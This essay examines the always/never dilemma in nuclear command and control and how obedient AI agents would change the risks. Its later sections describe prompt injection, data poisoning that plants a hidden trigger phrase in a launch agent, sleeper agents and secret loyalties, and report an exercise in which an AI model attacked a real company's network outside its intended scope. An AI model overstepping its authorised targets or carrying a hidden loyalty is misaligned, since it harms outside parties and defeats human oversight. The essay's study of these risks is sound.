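# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and what obedient AI would do to it

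## What the always/never dilemma is

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the command of nuclear weapons. A state that relies on these weapons for deterrence wants them to work every time its legitimate leader orders their use and at no other time, but measures that serve one of these aims often weaken the other. People make both aims harder to meet, because any of the analysts, advisers, commanders and crews involved between the first warning of an attack and the launch of a missile might act without an order or fail to carry one out. Perfect obedience from all of them would prevent a rogue launch, but it would also prevent anyone from refusing a genuine order that the leader should never have given.

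Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named the dilemma. His *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), testimony to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, briefly states it. The always requirement is that nuclear weapons must work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack. Deterrence depends on this, because an adversary who believed a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike first, and early, in any crisis. The never requirement is that no one may set off a nuclear weapon by accident or without a legitimate order. Even one such detonation would be a disaster and might start an escalation that threatens civilization.

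According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, a weapon must always detonate on an intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. The department also limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. In normal conditions, that chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, the limit is one in a million per accident.

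Predelegation, or advance permission for subordinates to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, shows how the two requirements conflict. It protects the arsenal against an attack that kills the leadership, but Feaver warned that it also raises the risk of unauthorized use, or of use by someone confused in battle. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code, has the opposite effect. It can stop a thief from using the weapon, but also a loyal crew whose code never arrives. The choice of explosive involves the same tradeoff. Some warheads contain a high explosive that resists shock and heat, which makes an accidental detonation less likely, but it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind and doesn't fit in every weapon. Feaver concluded that no single balance is best, since the right one shifts with technology and a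 country's adversaries.

Specialists also call these two aims positive control, the assurance that the weapons can always be used on command, and negative control, the assurance that nobody can use them without a command. However, the Department of Defense also uses "positive control" to mean secure custody, which falls under negative control.

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a book chapter by Feaver and Geers on nuclear and cyber conflict, adds civilian control as a third requirement, turning the dilemma into a trilemma. Elected leaders want much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over conventional forces. This is a separate requirement because a weapon could be perfectly reliable and perfectly safe from accidents even if generals decided when to fire it. Feaver and Geers point out that officers may want to use nuclear weapons to save their forces,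 while civilians might accept losing those forces to keep a war from growing. In their account, predelegation strengthens "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control.

### The US launch chain

The launch chain is the sequence of warning, advice, decision, authentication, transmission and execution. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructed the US chain from public documents and interviews with former officials.

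The process usually begins with the warning analyst. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and ground radars can pick up an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. Analysts must then detect the launch against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, work out whether it threatens the United States or its interests, and notify the command centers. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) draws this account of their duties from a 2011 instruction released under freedom-of-information law by US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. To guard against error, analysts look for agreement between two sensors that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar. Even so, Strategic Command concedes in the instruction that the potential for anomalous reports "can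 never be eliminated".

A small version of the always/never dilemma already exists at this post. Commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field in exchange for speed. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release one of these warnings, which reduces slips. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one action.

If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with military and civilian advisers. The commander of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options, and the others' only role is to speak if asked. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in a 2021 memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service that his position was in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear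 Launch Authority*, reported that notifications during exercises and real missile events often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the call. In the most threatening cases, Blair wrote, the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the time to decide to six minutes or less. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar estimate of under ten minutes, out of a flight time of around half an hour for missiles from Russia.

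The president has sole authority to order a launch, which means that the president needs no one's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The National Security Council first wrote the policy down in 1948. A military aide stays close to the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds the prepared strike options. Published accounts differ on its other contents; Knight-Boyle lists communications equipment among them, but Blair wrote that there is none. After choosing an option, the president reads a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", to officers in a command center, most likely the Pentagon's. The code shows that the speaker is the president but does not unlock anything.

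The officers who authenticate the president then take a minute or two to draft and transmit the launch order, an encrypted message of about 150 characters that contains the war plan, the time of launch, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons, which is legal and political, from the physical ability to use them. In the United States the president has all of the authority, but the ability is spread among people much further down the chain of command, including these officers.

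These officers and the commander of Strategic Command are also the last people with enough information to question an order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of that command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to order a strike, whoever took the call would have a duty to first ask for more information. There is little time to do this. Blair argued that once the order goes out, Strategic Command receives it at the same moment as the crews, and a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

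At the end of the chain of command, the launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people and could happen about 15 minutes after the order. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still fly if the other three crews, six officers in all, refused. No one can recall the missiles after launch. The crews can confirm that an order is authentic, but Knight-Boyle notes that they have effectively no way to learn why the president gave it, or whether an attack on the United States is under way.

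### Hardware, software and wetware

Feaver sorts everything in this chain into three layers. Hardware is the technology, such as a coded lock. He uses "software" to mean rules and procedures, such as who keeps the codes and who may release them. "Wetware" is the human element, including the reliability of the people who apply the rules and the relations between soldiers and politicians. He told the senators that software matters more than hardware in nuclear command and that wetware matters more than either.

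Past reviews of the US system support that ranking, since Feaver reports that they found faulty procedures and human problems more often than faulty equipment. He also described a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds, which senior commanders may never hear about. A restriction that seems to serve the never requirement can therefore leave senior commanders with less control than they think.

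Feaver argued for keeping people in the launch sequence, even though they can introduce risks. Engineers have been able for decades to build a system without them, but every generation of leaders has judged the idea foolhardy because people can also reduce risks. Feaver's test for subordinates was whether they would do what they were supposed to do, "no more and no less", but also "with appropriate judgment". These requirements can conflict, because an officer with judgment will sometimes do less than an order requires.

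### Orders that no one should carry out

Whether doing less is a fault depends on the order. An unsound order comes from the legitimate authority but is reckless, unlawful or based on false information. It differs from unauthorized use, which the legitimate authority never ordered and which may involve a rogue insider, a thief or someone who forged an order. Blair warned that the US system could quickly execute an unsound order, one that is "horrifyingly misguided, illegal, or both". Such orders are now the main concern of US reformers. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, earlier reforms were meant to prevent unauthorized launches and accidents, whereas current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike.

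Set against the two possible results, the three situations give six outcomes.

| Situation | Launch | No launch |
|---|---|---|
| Justified order | Always requirement met | Always requirement fails |
| Unsound order | Always requirement formally met; a needless nuclear attack | Always requirement formally fails; a needless attack averted |
| No legitimate order | Never requirement fails | Never requirement met |

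The never requirement, as officials and scholars usually state it, covers only the bottom row. A launch that follows an unsound order is neither accidental nor unauthorized, because the order still comes from the right person through the right channel with the right codes. The launch therefore falls under the always requirement, and anyone who stops it has, formally, made the system fail.

Some wordings of the never requirement narrow the gap. Lewis and Tertrais write that the weapons should never launch "if no legal order has been given", which also rules out launches on unlawful orders but still allows most launches on reckless or mistaken ones. A president who retaliates in good faith against an apparent attack that turns out to be a radar fault may well have given a legal order, and military lawyers will have reviewed the chosen strike plan long before.

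The gap also appears in how the US military measures its own reliability. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction in which Strategic Command defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The services must estimate the chance that crews finish within the system's time limit. Under this definition, a dead radio, a mishandled code, a deliberate refusal and a crew that runs out of time while asking for confirmation all count equally as failures. In an example Hayes gives with invented figures, a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and acts on a valid order 85 percent of the time, so the combined probability is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent. Strategic Command does not combine the two figures and uses the crew figure only to find deficiencies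 and trends, but an officer who stopped a war that began with a false alarm would still count as a deficiency.

The never requirement leaves out unsound orders because someone other than the president would otherwise have to decide which orders are unsound. In practice, unelected officers would make that decision. This would weaken civilian control, and it would also weaken deterrence if adversaries came to think that officers might refuse a justified order too. The crew in its bunker usually cannot tell whether the order it has received is justified or unsound.

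The omission still matters. Knight-Boyle judges the US system to be strongly protected against accidental and unauthorized launches by locks, codes and rules that require several people to act together. She finds that protection against an illegal, mistaken or unnecessary launch ordered by the president depends on people's willingness to resist. In Feaver's terms, hardware and software guard against the launches in the bottom row of the table, but only "wetware", meaning people, guards against those in the middle row.

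### Obedient agents

Economists and AI researchers call the person or office giving orders the principal, and whoever or whatever acts on the principal's behalf the agent. In the US launch chain, the president is the principal and everyone below is an agent. An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants. Such a system may still be incompetent, and what its principal wants may be unwise.

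From here on, an obedient agent is an AI system that carries out its principal's orders as intended and does nothing of consequence without them. A system that follows a badly worded command literally, and so produces a result nobody wanted, does not meet this definition. An obedient agent can still ask questions. At a warning post, it could report that two sensors disagree, much as Kehler expected an officer to ask for more information. If the president heard the doubt and confirmed the order, the agent would proceed.

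No existing system fits this description. The obedient agent is an idealization that helps separate the effects of obedience from the effects of malfunction. Real machine-learning systems can fail in ways that have nothing to do with their aims. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, discuss one such weakness, the "adversarial example", which is an input that an attacker designs so that a trained model reliably does the wrong thing. They also restate the always/never dilemma as a computer security policy under which the system must always let authorized personnel detect threats that call for a nuclear response and launch one, and must never let unauthorized personnel launch. This policy also leaves out unsound orders, because it governs who may launch and sets no condition on whether they should.

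No public evidence shows that any state has given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais surveyed the nuclear-armed states in 2019 and described launch chains that all depend on people. Stated US policy, as summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), keeps a human "in the loop".

Such a change would affect the refusal rate, which is the probability that subordinates stop an order. A human chain of command has one refusal rate for justified orders and another for unsound ones, and both can be above zero. If obedient agents held every post below the president, both rates would be zero. Justified orders would go through and nobody below the president would launch without an order, which would improve the outcomes in the top and bottom rows of the table. In the middle row, however, every unsound order that the president confirmed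 would end in a launch.

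## How unauthorized use is prevented among people

Someone who wants to use a nuclear weapon without an order has to reach one, make it work and get past the other people on duty. The United States has put barriers at each step. None is complete, and several depend on people following rules they have sometimes ignored.

### Sensors and locks

The innermost barrier is the environmental sensing device, which prevents a nuclear detonation until the weapon has gone through the physical events of a real delivery. Feaver gives spin, gravity and a change in altitude as examples, and they must occur in the exact sequence of an intended use. In a ballistic missile, the devices close the arming circuits during the launch phase, according to the National Security Archive's summary of a history by Stevens. A bomb that falls off a truck will therefore not produce a nuclear explosion, and a thief cannot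 simply set off a stolen warhead where it stands. The device does not protect against a crew that launches its own missile, because an unauthorized flight has the same acceleration and spin as an authorized one.

PALs, the coded locks, close part of this gap because, as Feaver and Geers put it, they separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. Members of Congress pressed for them, and the military fitted them to weapons in remote places close to likely battlefields, where theft or capture was a serious worry, but the locks never covered the whole arsenal. The *Nuclear Weapons Surety Annual Report to The President* (1989), a declassified report by the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy, lists 31 entries for weapons in the stockpile. Eighteen had a PAL, two types of artillery shell had combination locks, and eleven had neither. Those eleven included every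 warhead on a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Every weapon stored on foreign soil had one of the two kinds of lock.

Minuteman missiles, which sit in silos in the American interior, had a coded lock in the launch system instead of the warhead. How much protection it gave is disputed. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the crews' "enable" panel had to show eight zeros before the missiles would accept a launch command, and that every crew knew this. The Air Force told Congress that no crew had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's evidence includes a 1973 technical manual that lists eight zeros as the code switches' normal setting, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else.

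The code's location matters more than its exact digits. Blair also quotes the declassified 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. According to that history, the command had to remove the enable code from the launch centers to eliminate their "independent launch capability". The crews therefore had the code at hand before the change, and afterward it arrived with the launch order.

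Ballistic-missile submarines had even less protection of this kind. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1991) wrote that a captain and several officers could physically launch their missiles without higher authorization, and that the Navy could not have stopped a determined crew. Crews now need unlocking codes, which they receive with the launch order.

### Two people and a code

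The two-person rule requires at least two people to take part in any step that involves a nuclear weapon. Its form differs between countries. Lewis and Tertrais describe systems in which two people must act at the same moment, others in which each person holds half of a code, and others in which a separate official verifies the order and reports through a separate chain. A state can also send separate orders to the units that hold the missiles and those that hold the warheads.

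The two launch switches in a Minuteman launch center were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not turn both keys, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, an account of a preserved launch site. A launch needed two "votes", and the second could come from another launch center or an airborne command post. Abrams added that any other center in the squadron could send an "inhibit" command as well as withhold its own vote. An unauthorized launch would therefore have needed at least four officers in two places, with no intervention from the others.

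The two-person rule stops a lone officer but not a group that agrees to act together. It also depends on the second person paying attention. Blair wrote that Minuteman crews had long slept on duty in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force had ignored the violations. The command later wanted to save money by using fewer crews, so it decided to let officers nap during their shifts to make up for the heavier schedule. Because one officer would now be asleep, it moved the enable code out of the launch centers, and this became one of the most important protections against an unauthorized Minuteman launch.

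Authentication codes address a different problem, which is false orders. They let a crew reject an order from an impostor, unless the impostor has stolen or forged the code. But checking codes only restrains people who want to obey the rules. It can't stop a crew that is physically able to launch and intends to do so without an order. Codes also offer little protection against a senior officer who holds valid ones. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with predelegated authority is necessarily able to make an unauthorized launch look authorized to all subordinates.

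### Screening

Each of these barriers can fail if unreliable people hold key posts, so the US military also screens the people. The Personnel Reliability Program dates from the early 1960s. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how it worked. Candidates went through a security investigation, a check of medical and personnel records and an interview before an official certified them for nuclear duty. Posts with access to weapons were classed as "controlled", or as "critical" if they also involved technical knowledge of the weapons. Supervisors then watched for drinking, debt, illness or erratic behavior, and could suspend or permanently remove anyone who no longer met the standard. The observation must still be "frequent and consistent", according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

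Abrams collected the program's totals from the Defense Department's annual reports for 1975 to 1990.

| Year | People certified | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals and alcohol for 11 percent. Another 20 percent were for mental, physical or character traits, and the rest were for courts-martial and convictions, poor attitude or negligence. Abrams attributed most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

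GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) gives a more recent count. At the end of 2016 the program covered 10,603 people. The Air Force had by then moved its security forces into a separate program, which covered another 36,464, so the combined figure of 47,067 is the fairer comparison with 1990.

These figures count only the people the military found unfit. Abrams inferred from the 1990 total that at least 1,900 "unstable individuals" were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time, but the 1,900 were people the military had removed over a year. The number still on duty depends on how long a problem lasts before someone notices it. If each of them had been unfit for six months before removal, about 950 would have been serving at any moment; if for two years, 3,800. Abrams's figure matches a delay of one year, but nobody published the actual delay. Anyone supervisors never caught would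 add to the number. When Abrams raised a similar concern in 1985, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with the program, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported.

The figures do not measure the risk of a launch either. A person removed for marijuana or a bad attitude had not tried to use a weapon, and someone planning to use one might have had a clean record. A falling removal rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean better recruits or less careful supervisors.

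Events at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State show what screening can miss. Between January 1989 and January 1990, a Marine guard shot himself in a watchtower there, and police linked two fire-control technicians and a former commander of a submarine group at the base to separate killings. Abrams reported that all four men had been certified and that recent reviews had found no problems. Fire-control technicians belong to the crew that would carry out a launch order. In the last case, according to the Navy, a technician killed three people and then himself, although a lawyer for his family disputed this. GAO found that his peers knew he carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and talked about being willing to kill, but that the program's supervisors knew none of this. A Pentagon official told the auditors that supervisors rarely learned of problems from peers. GAO's review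 covered only four sites, but the Navy's own investigators also noted that servicemen were reluctant to inform on each other.

None of these men tried to use a nuclear weapon. The cases show that dangerous people could pass the screening, but not whether they could have got past the locks and their colleagues. The screening may also weaken in war, when it matters most. By 1991 the Pentagon described it as a peacetime program whose procedures "may be impractical" in wartime.

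### Assertive and delegative control

Under assertive control, the leader keeps the ability to use the weapons, and the people who hold them cannot use them until higher command sends a code or a component. Under delegative control, field commanders have that ability, and only their orders and discipline keep them from using the weapons without authorization. The distinction is about ability rather than legal authority, which a president alone can hold under either arrangement.

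States shift between delegating launch authority and controlling it centrally as their fears change. Lewis and Tertrais attribute these shifts to how urgent a response seems, relations between civilians and the military, and domestic politics. A government that expects a surprise attack on its capital has reason to delegate, because its leader could be killed before sending the launch code. A government that fears a coup has reason to keep the codes, or even the warheads, away from its officers.

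A country can combine assertive and delegative control. In 1991, Abrams found no evidence that China had coded locks (PALs) on its weapons, but its missiles stood without warheads and a crew needed two hours to prepare a launch. This kept control assertive but made a response slow. Control of American submarines at the time was close to fully delegative. Their crews had the means to fire because they had to be able to retaliate after an attack that might cut off their communications. Control can also become more delegative within days, even when the locks stay the same, because commanders in a crisis may hand out release codes early to avoid delay.

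### Officers who gained or claimed more power

In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off the ground". Feaver and Geers, who report the remark, add that LeMay had argued since 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if Washington were destroyed, and later believed he had this authority in practice.

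The declassified record supports only part of that belief. In May 1957, President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. LeMay would probably have had time to telephone the president if bombers were gathering on Soviet airfields, so he seems to have claimed more authority than Eisenhower meant to give. But Feaver and Geers warn that the public record of these permissions is "murky", and LeMay's boast to a commission doesn't prove that he would have acted on it.

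The second case took place at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Connor, in *Military ‘bypassed JFK’ in Cuba crisis*, reported that Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan had found that officers "jerry-rigged" the new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. Sagan also said that when investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

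The base's historian gives a different account of who was responsible. In *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, Hallsell (2022) writes that General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor, ordered the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the first missiles before the contractor had finished testing them. Andrus's men had to "kluge the system", and the first missile went on alert on October 27. *Building Malmstrom’s Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) also attributes the order to Strategic Air Command.

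In both accounts, officers improvised a way to launch the missiles. The accounts differ on whether local officers gave themselves this capability or a four-star general told them to create it, and Hallsell's 2022 account includes no altered evidence. The two may still be compatible. Power's order to make the missiles ready was not presidential permission for a crew to fire them alone, and a hurried repair could have produced an independent launch capability that nobody in Washington had approved. In both accounts, officers had the physical means to launch before the intended safeguards were in place. Neither account suggests that anyone at Malmstrom planned to launch without an order.

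In Algeria, the danger was that rebels might capture a weapon. In April 1961 four French generals launched the Algiers putsch, a coup against President Charles de Gaulle, whom they suspected of preparing to give up Algeria. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), which introduces a study by Tertrais, recounts that France was about to carry out its fourth nuclear test in the Algerian desert. Technicians set off the device on April 25, as the coup was collapsing.

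Why they fired it that day is uncertain. The website Cockpit DZ quotes the physicist Yves Rocard as saying that they took no weather precautions, and that the purpose was to "rid the site of any atomic bomb" and make it less interesting to the rebels. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) leaves open whether Paris moved the test forward, and says only that the generals "conceivably might have" ended up with a device. A test device is also not a weapon that a pilot can load and drop. Even so, the episode shows how a safeguard that depends on loyal custodians can fail all at once when the army guarding a site changes sides.

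### The paradox of control

Colonel Andrus later said he had become convinced that no one had yet invented a weapon system "that professional Airmen could not outsmart". He meant it as praise, but it also fits Feaver's paradox of control, in which tight restrictions drive subordinates to find workarounds their superiors may never hear about.

The Minuteman code may be the clearest example. If Blair is right that the code was all zeros, the lock was formally in place but didn't hinder the crews, and a command whose first duty was to launch quickly had an obvious reason to prefer that. The sleeping crews had a more ordinary motive, since the two-person rule required tired officers to watch each other through long shifts underground. Blair also cites nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Most of them offer little evidence of workarounds,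 because the count includes mechanical faults, but some were deliberate violations of safety rules.

Screening creates the same incentive. Abrams noted that a commander who enforced drug rules strictly could lose people he needed, and so might tolerate some drug use. Commanders who were short of staff had sometimes put mentally unstable people on nuclear duty for short periods. In 2014 two Pentagon reviews found that the reliability programs had become too complex, and that frequent, intrusive inspections had made units more concerned with passing them than with whether their people were reliable. According to GAO, the Pentagon responded by simplifying the programs and changing the inspections.

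Restrictions can still work. The 1977 change to Minuteman was harder to evade than the earlier lock because the crews no longer had the code. But an attack could also keep the code from reaching them, so officers responsible for the always requirement may resist such a lock. Feaver warned the Senate that radical technical solutions risk being undone by changes in procedure or by the people who have to live with them.

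### Motive and access

Some of these risks come from people's motives or their condition. LeMay wanted to destroy the Soviet bombers first, the French generals wanted to keep Algeria, and the missile crews wanted to sleep. An obedient agent would have none of these motives and would not be drunk on duty. It would not strike early on its own judgment, join a coup or skip a safety step to save itself trouble.

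Malmstrom is harder to classify. If Power ordered the improvised launch capability, Andrus was obeying him, and the risk came from a commander's order and the physical access of the people who carried it out. An agent that obeyed Power would have done the same as Andrus, but one that obeyed only the president would have waited for the president's approval.

Other risks come from possession and access. Anyone who gets into a launch center and can operate the equipment can use an enable code kept there, and a bomb in storage is worth stealing however loyal the launch crews are. Abrams describes a reporter who posed as a fencing contractor and entered two Strategic Air Command weapons depots. Staff showed him gaps in the security and ways to disable the alarms, and he came close to four hydrogen bombs with one guard. None of this required a bad motive from anyone working there. Replacing the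 launch crews with obedient agents would not change these security jobs, which make up most of the workforce. Of the 47,067 people certified at the end of 2016, more than three-quarters belonged to the Air Force's security forces.

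## What an obedient machine leaves of the unauthorized risk

Obedient agents in every post below the president would rule out unauthorized use only if each agent could tell who its principal is and what the principal wants, and if nobody had secretly altered it. A perfectly obedient agent would not launch without an order, but an attacker who forges a convincing one can get it to launch.

### What obedience removes

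The gain would still be large. Obedient crews would have no motives of their own, and they wouldn't panic. A human crew that lost contact with headquarters during a war might conclude that the country had been destroyed and decide to fire while it still could, but an obedient agent would wait for orders. Human officers can also talk each other into a rogue launch, while nobody could recruit an obedient agent into one.

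*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggested that a state might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control, and that this could especially attract a regime that fears a coup. The remaining risk of unauthorized use would then depend on those people, the messages they send and the machines that receive them.

### Forged orders

An agent that obeys its principal still has to establish who is giving the order. If an intruder stole the president's code, learned the format of a launch order and sent a message correct in every character, an obedient agent would carry out the order.

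A human missile crew would probably also carry out a forged order, since it can check only that the order looks authentic. People have a better chance of catching the forgery higher up, where an officer who talks to the president might notice that the voice or the timing seems wrong. A capable AI agent might notice this too and could ask for confirmation, but that helps only if the answer comes through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

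Faked speech makes it harder to verify who gave an order. Avin and Amadae warned in 2019 that machine learning could produce lifelike videos of people saying things they had never said. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, added that an adversary could fabricate statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. Authentication codes remove the need to rely on a voice or a face, and good cryptography can make a code impractical to break. But Avin and Amadae point out that no such guarantee covers the whole system of computers and people around the code. An attacker would therefore try to steal the code or trick someone into using it.

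Participants in a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists held in February 2025 thought AI could also help the defenders verify identities and signals, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

Agents built on language models have a further weakness because they read orders and ordinary information as the same kind of text. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document or web page and hopes that the model will treat it as an order. The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5.5 model against such attacks, and the model did about as well as its predecessor or better on every test of this kind reported in the company's *System Card* (2026). That is progress, but a comparison with an older model doesn't show that the new one would withstand an attack by a determined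 state.

Forgery also threatens the always requirement. An obedient agent would follow a forged order to stand down as faithfully as a forged order to launch, so an enemy could try to disarm a country with one false message just before an attack.

### Contested authority

Sometimes the codes are genuine and the dispute is over who may use them. Imagine an attack destroys the capital. The vice president believes the president is dead and orders retaliation, while the president, alive in a damaged bunker, orders the forces to wait. Both have valid credentials. A machine instructed to obey the president would still need someone to settle which of them holds the office.

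The agent's designers could make it obey a person or an office. If it obeys a person, it will have no principal once that person dies, and it may go on obeying a leader who has lost an election. If it obeys an office, it needs a rule for deciding who holds the office and a trusted source for the facts that the rule depends on. The simplest rule would be to obey whoever has the codes, but then anyone who seized the codes would become the principal.

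Obedience gives only limited protection against coups. At the Algerian test site in 1961, obedient guards loyal to de Gaulle would not have changed sides. But if plotters had captured the means of giving orders in Paris, the same guards would have obeyed them without hesitation. Human officers in a disputed succession would probably telephone colleagues, follow the news and take sides. That can split an army, but it also makes it harder for a usurper to take control of the whole army at once.

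Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes a hypothetical government that buys robots to replace its soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots obey illegal orders that could enable a coup. The scenario doesn't involve nuclear weapons, but any designer of a nuclear agent would face the same problem, for example with a president who refuses to leave office after a court has ended their term and who may still have working nuclear codes.

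The agents could suspend all launches until the dispute is over. This would protect the never requirement, but it would leave the country unable to retaliate for hours or weeks, and an adversary would know it. Someone has to choose between these risks before the crisis begins, and the agents' obedience doesn't make that choice easier.

### Standing instructions

Predelegation to an obedient agent would consist of standing instructions. Eagerness to fight would not lead the agent to interpret them too broadly, as it may have led LeMay to do with Eisenhower's instructions, but the agent would still have to decide whether the conditions in its own instructions had been met.

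Suppose the instruction is to retaliate if a nuclear explosion has destroyed the capital and no one in authority has answered for six hours. Its author was thinking of a missile attack by a known enemy. Then a terrorist group sets off a single bomb in the capital, or one of the country's own weapons explodes there by accident, and the blast cuts communications. These events meet the instruction's conditions, but retaliation would kill people in a country that had done nothing. The agent is supposed to carry out orders as intended, but the author had no intention about a case they had not considered. The agent also cannot ask what to do, because the instruction applies only when no one in authority is answering.

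Older automated systems follow rules people wrote. According to Horowitz and colleagues, these systems can be more reliable than people in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones, because they can only follow their rules. A modern AI model can infer what an instruction probably means, but the inference may be wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a cybersecurity exercise in which its Claude Opus 4.7 model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. A setup error had left the exercise connected to the internet, where a real company had a similar name, and the instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead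 much less often.

Explicit limits can therefore help, if the person writing the instruction thinks of them. Shanahan expects that enforcing what advanced agents must not do will be far harder than directing them toward a task. A nuclear instruction would need limits for cases no one has ever seen, and nobody could correct it after the first launch.

It is debatable whether a launch on a misread instruction would count as unauthorized, because the leader's words permitted it but the leader never ordered that attack. Either way, whoever wrote the instruction would be partly responsible for the mistake.

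### Tampering and hidden loyalties

An agent can also obey the wrong person. Its makers or an intruder could train it to serve the official principal in every ordinary situation but someone else in critical ones. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty.

One way to create it is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A contractor could, for example, add examples that teach a launch agent to treat a certain phrase in a routine weather report as a valid order. The agent would pass every drill, because no drill would contain the phrase. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop judged that the risk of data poisoning was still high. Researchers have also built demonstration "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them.

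One act of tampering could affect many systems. Forethought warns that an AI system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems it helps to build, and that a whole AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems. A foreign service that recruits a human officer gains only that officer, who may get caught drinking, back out or confess.

The signs that supervisors look for in people, such as debt or erratic behavior, would not help here. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the models, training data and training code, but it expects hidden loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the developer is far ahead of the auditors technically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate threat and rates the risk from it as low. That rating applies to the company's own models in their present uses, and foreign intelligence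 services would have much more reason to engineer misalignment in a model that controlled a nuclear arsenal.

Coded locks would limit the damage, since a corrupted agent in a launch center couldn't fire without the unlocking code. They would protect less against corruption in the command center that sends the launch order, because an agent that replaced the officers there would also handle the unlocking codes.

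An attacker might not need to tamper with the agent. Avin and Amadae note that satellites, planning simulators and other systems at the edge of nuclear command receive less scrutiny than the core, and that a hostile state could try to become a component supplier. They concede that it is hard to trace how such a breach would lead to an unauthorized launch. With an obedient agent, the attacker might use the breach to send a false order or a false report that a condition in a standing instruction had been met.

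### Copies that fail together

Two copies of the same model could satisfy the two-person rule on paper, but whatever fools one copy will probably fool the other.

If four officers each have an even chance of spotting a forged order and judge it independently, the forgery gets past all of them about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). If four copies of a model have the same even chance but always reach the same verdict, it gets past them 50 percent of the time, the same as with one copy. These figures are the two extremes, because real officers share training and habits, and real copies don't always agree. Copies are likely to be closer to the 50 percent figure.

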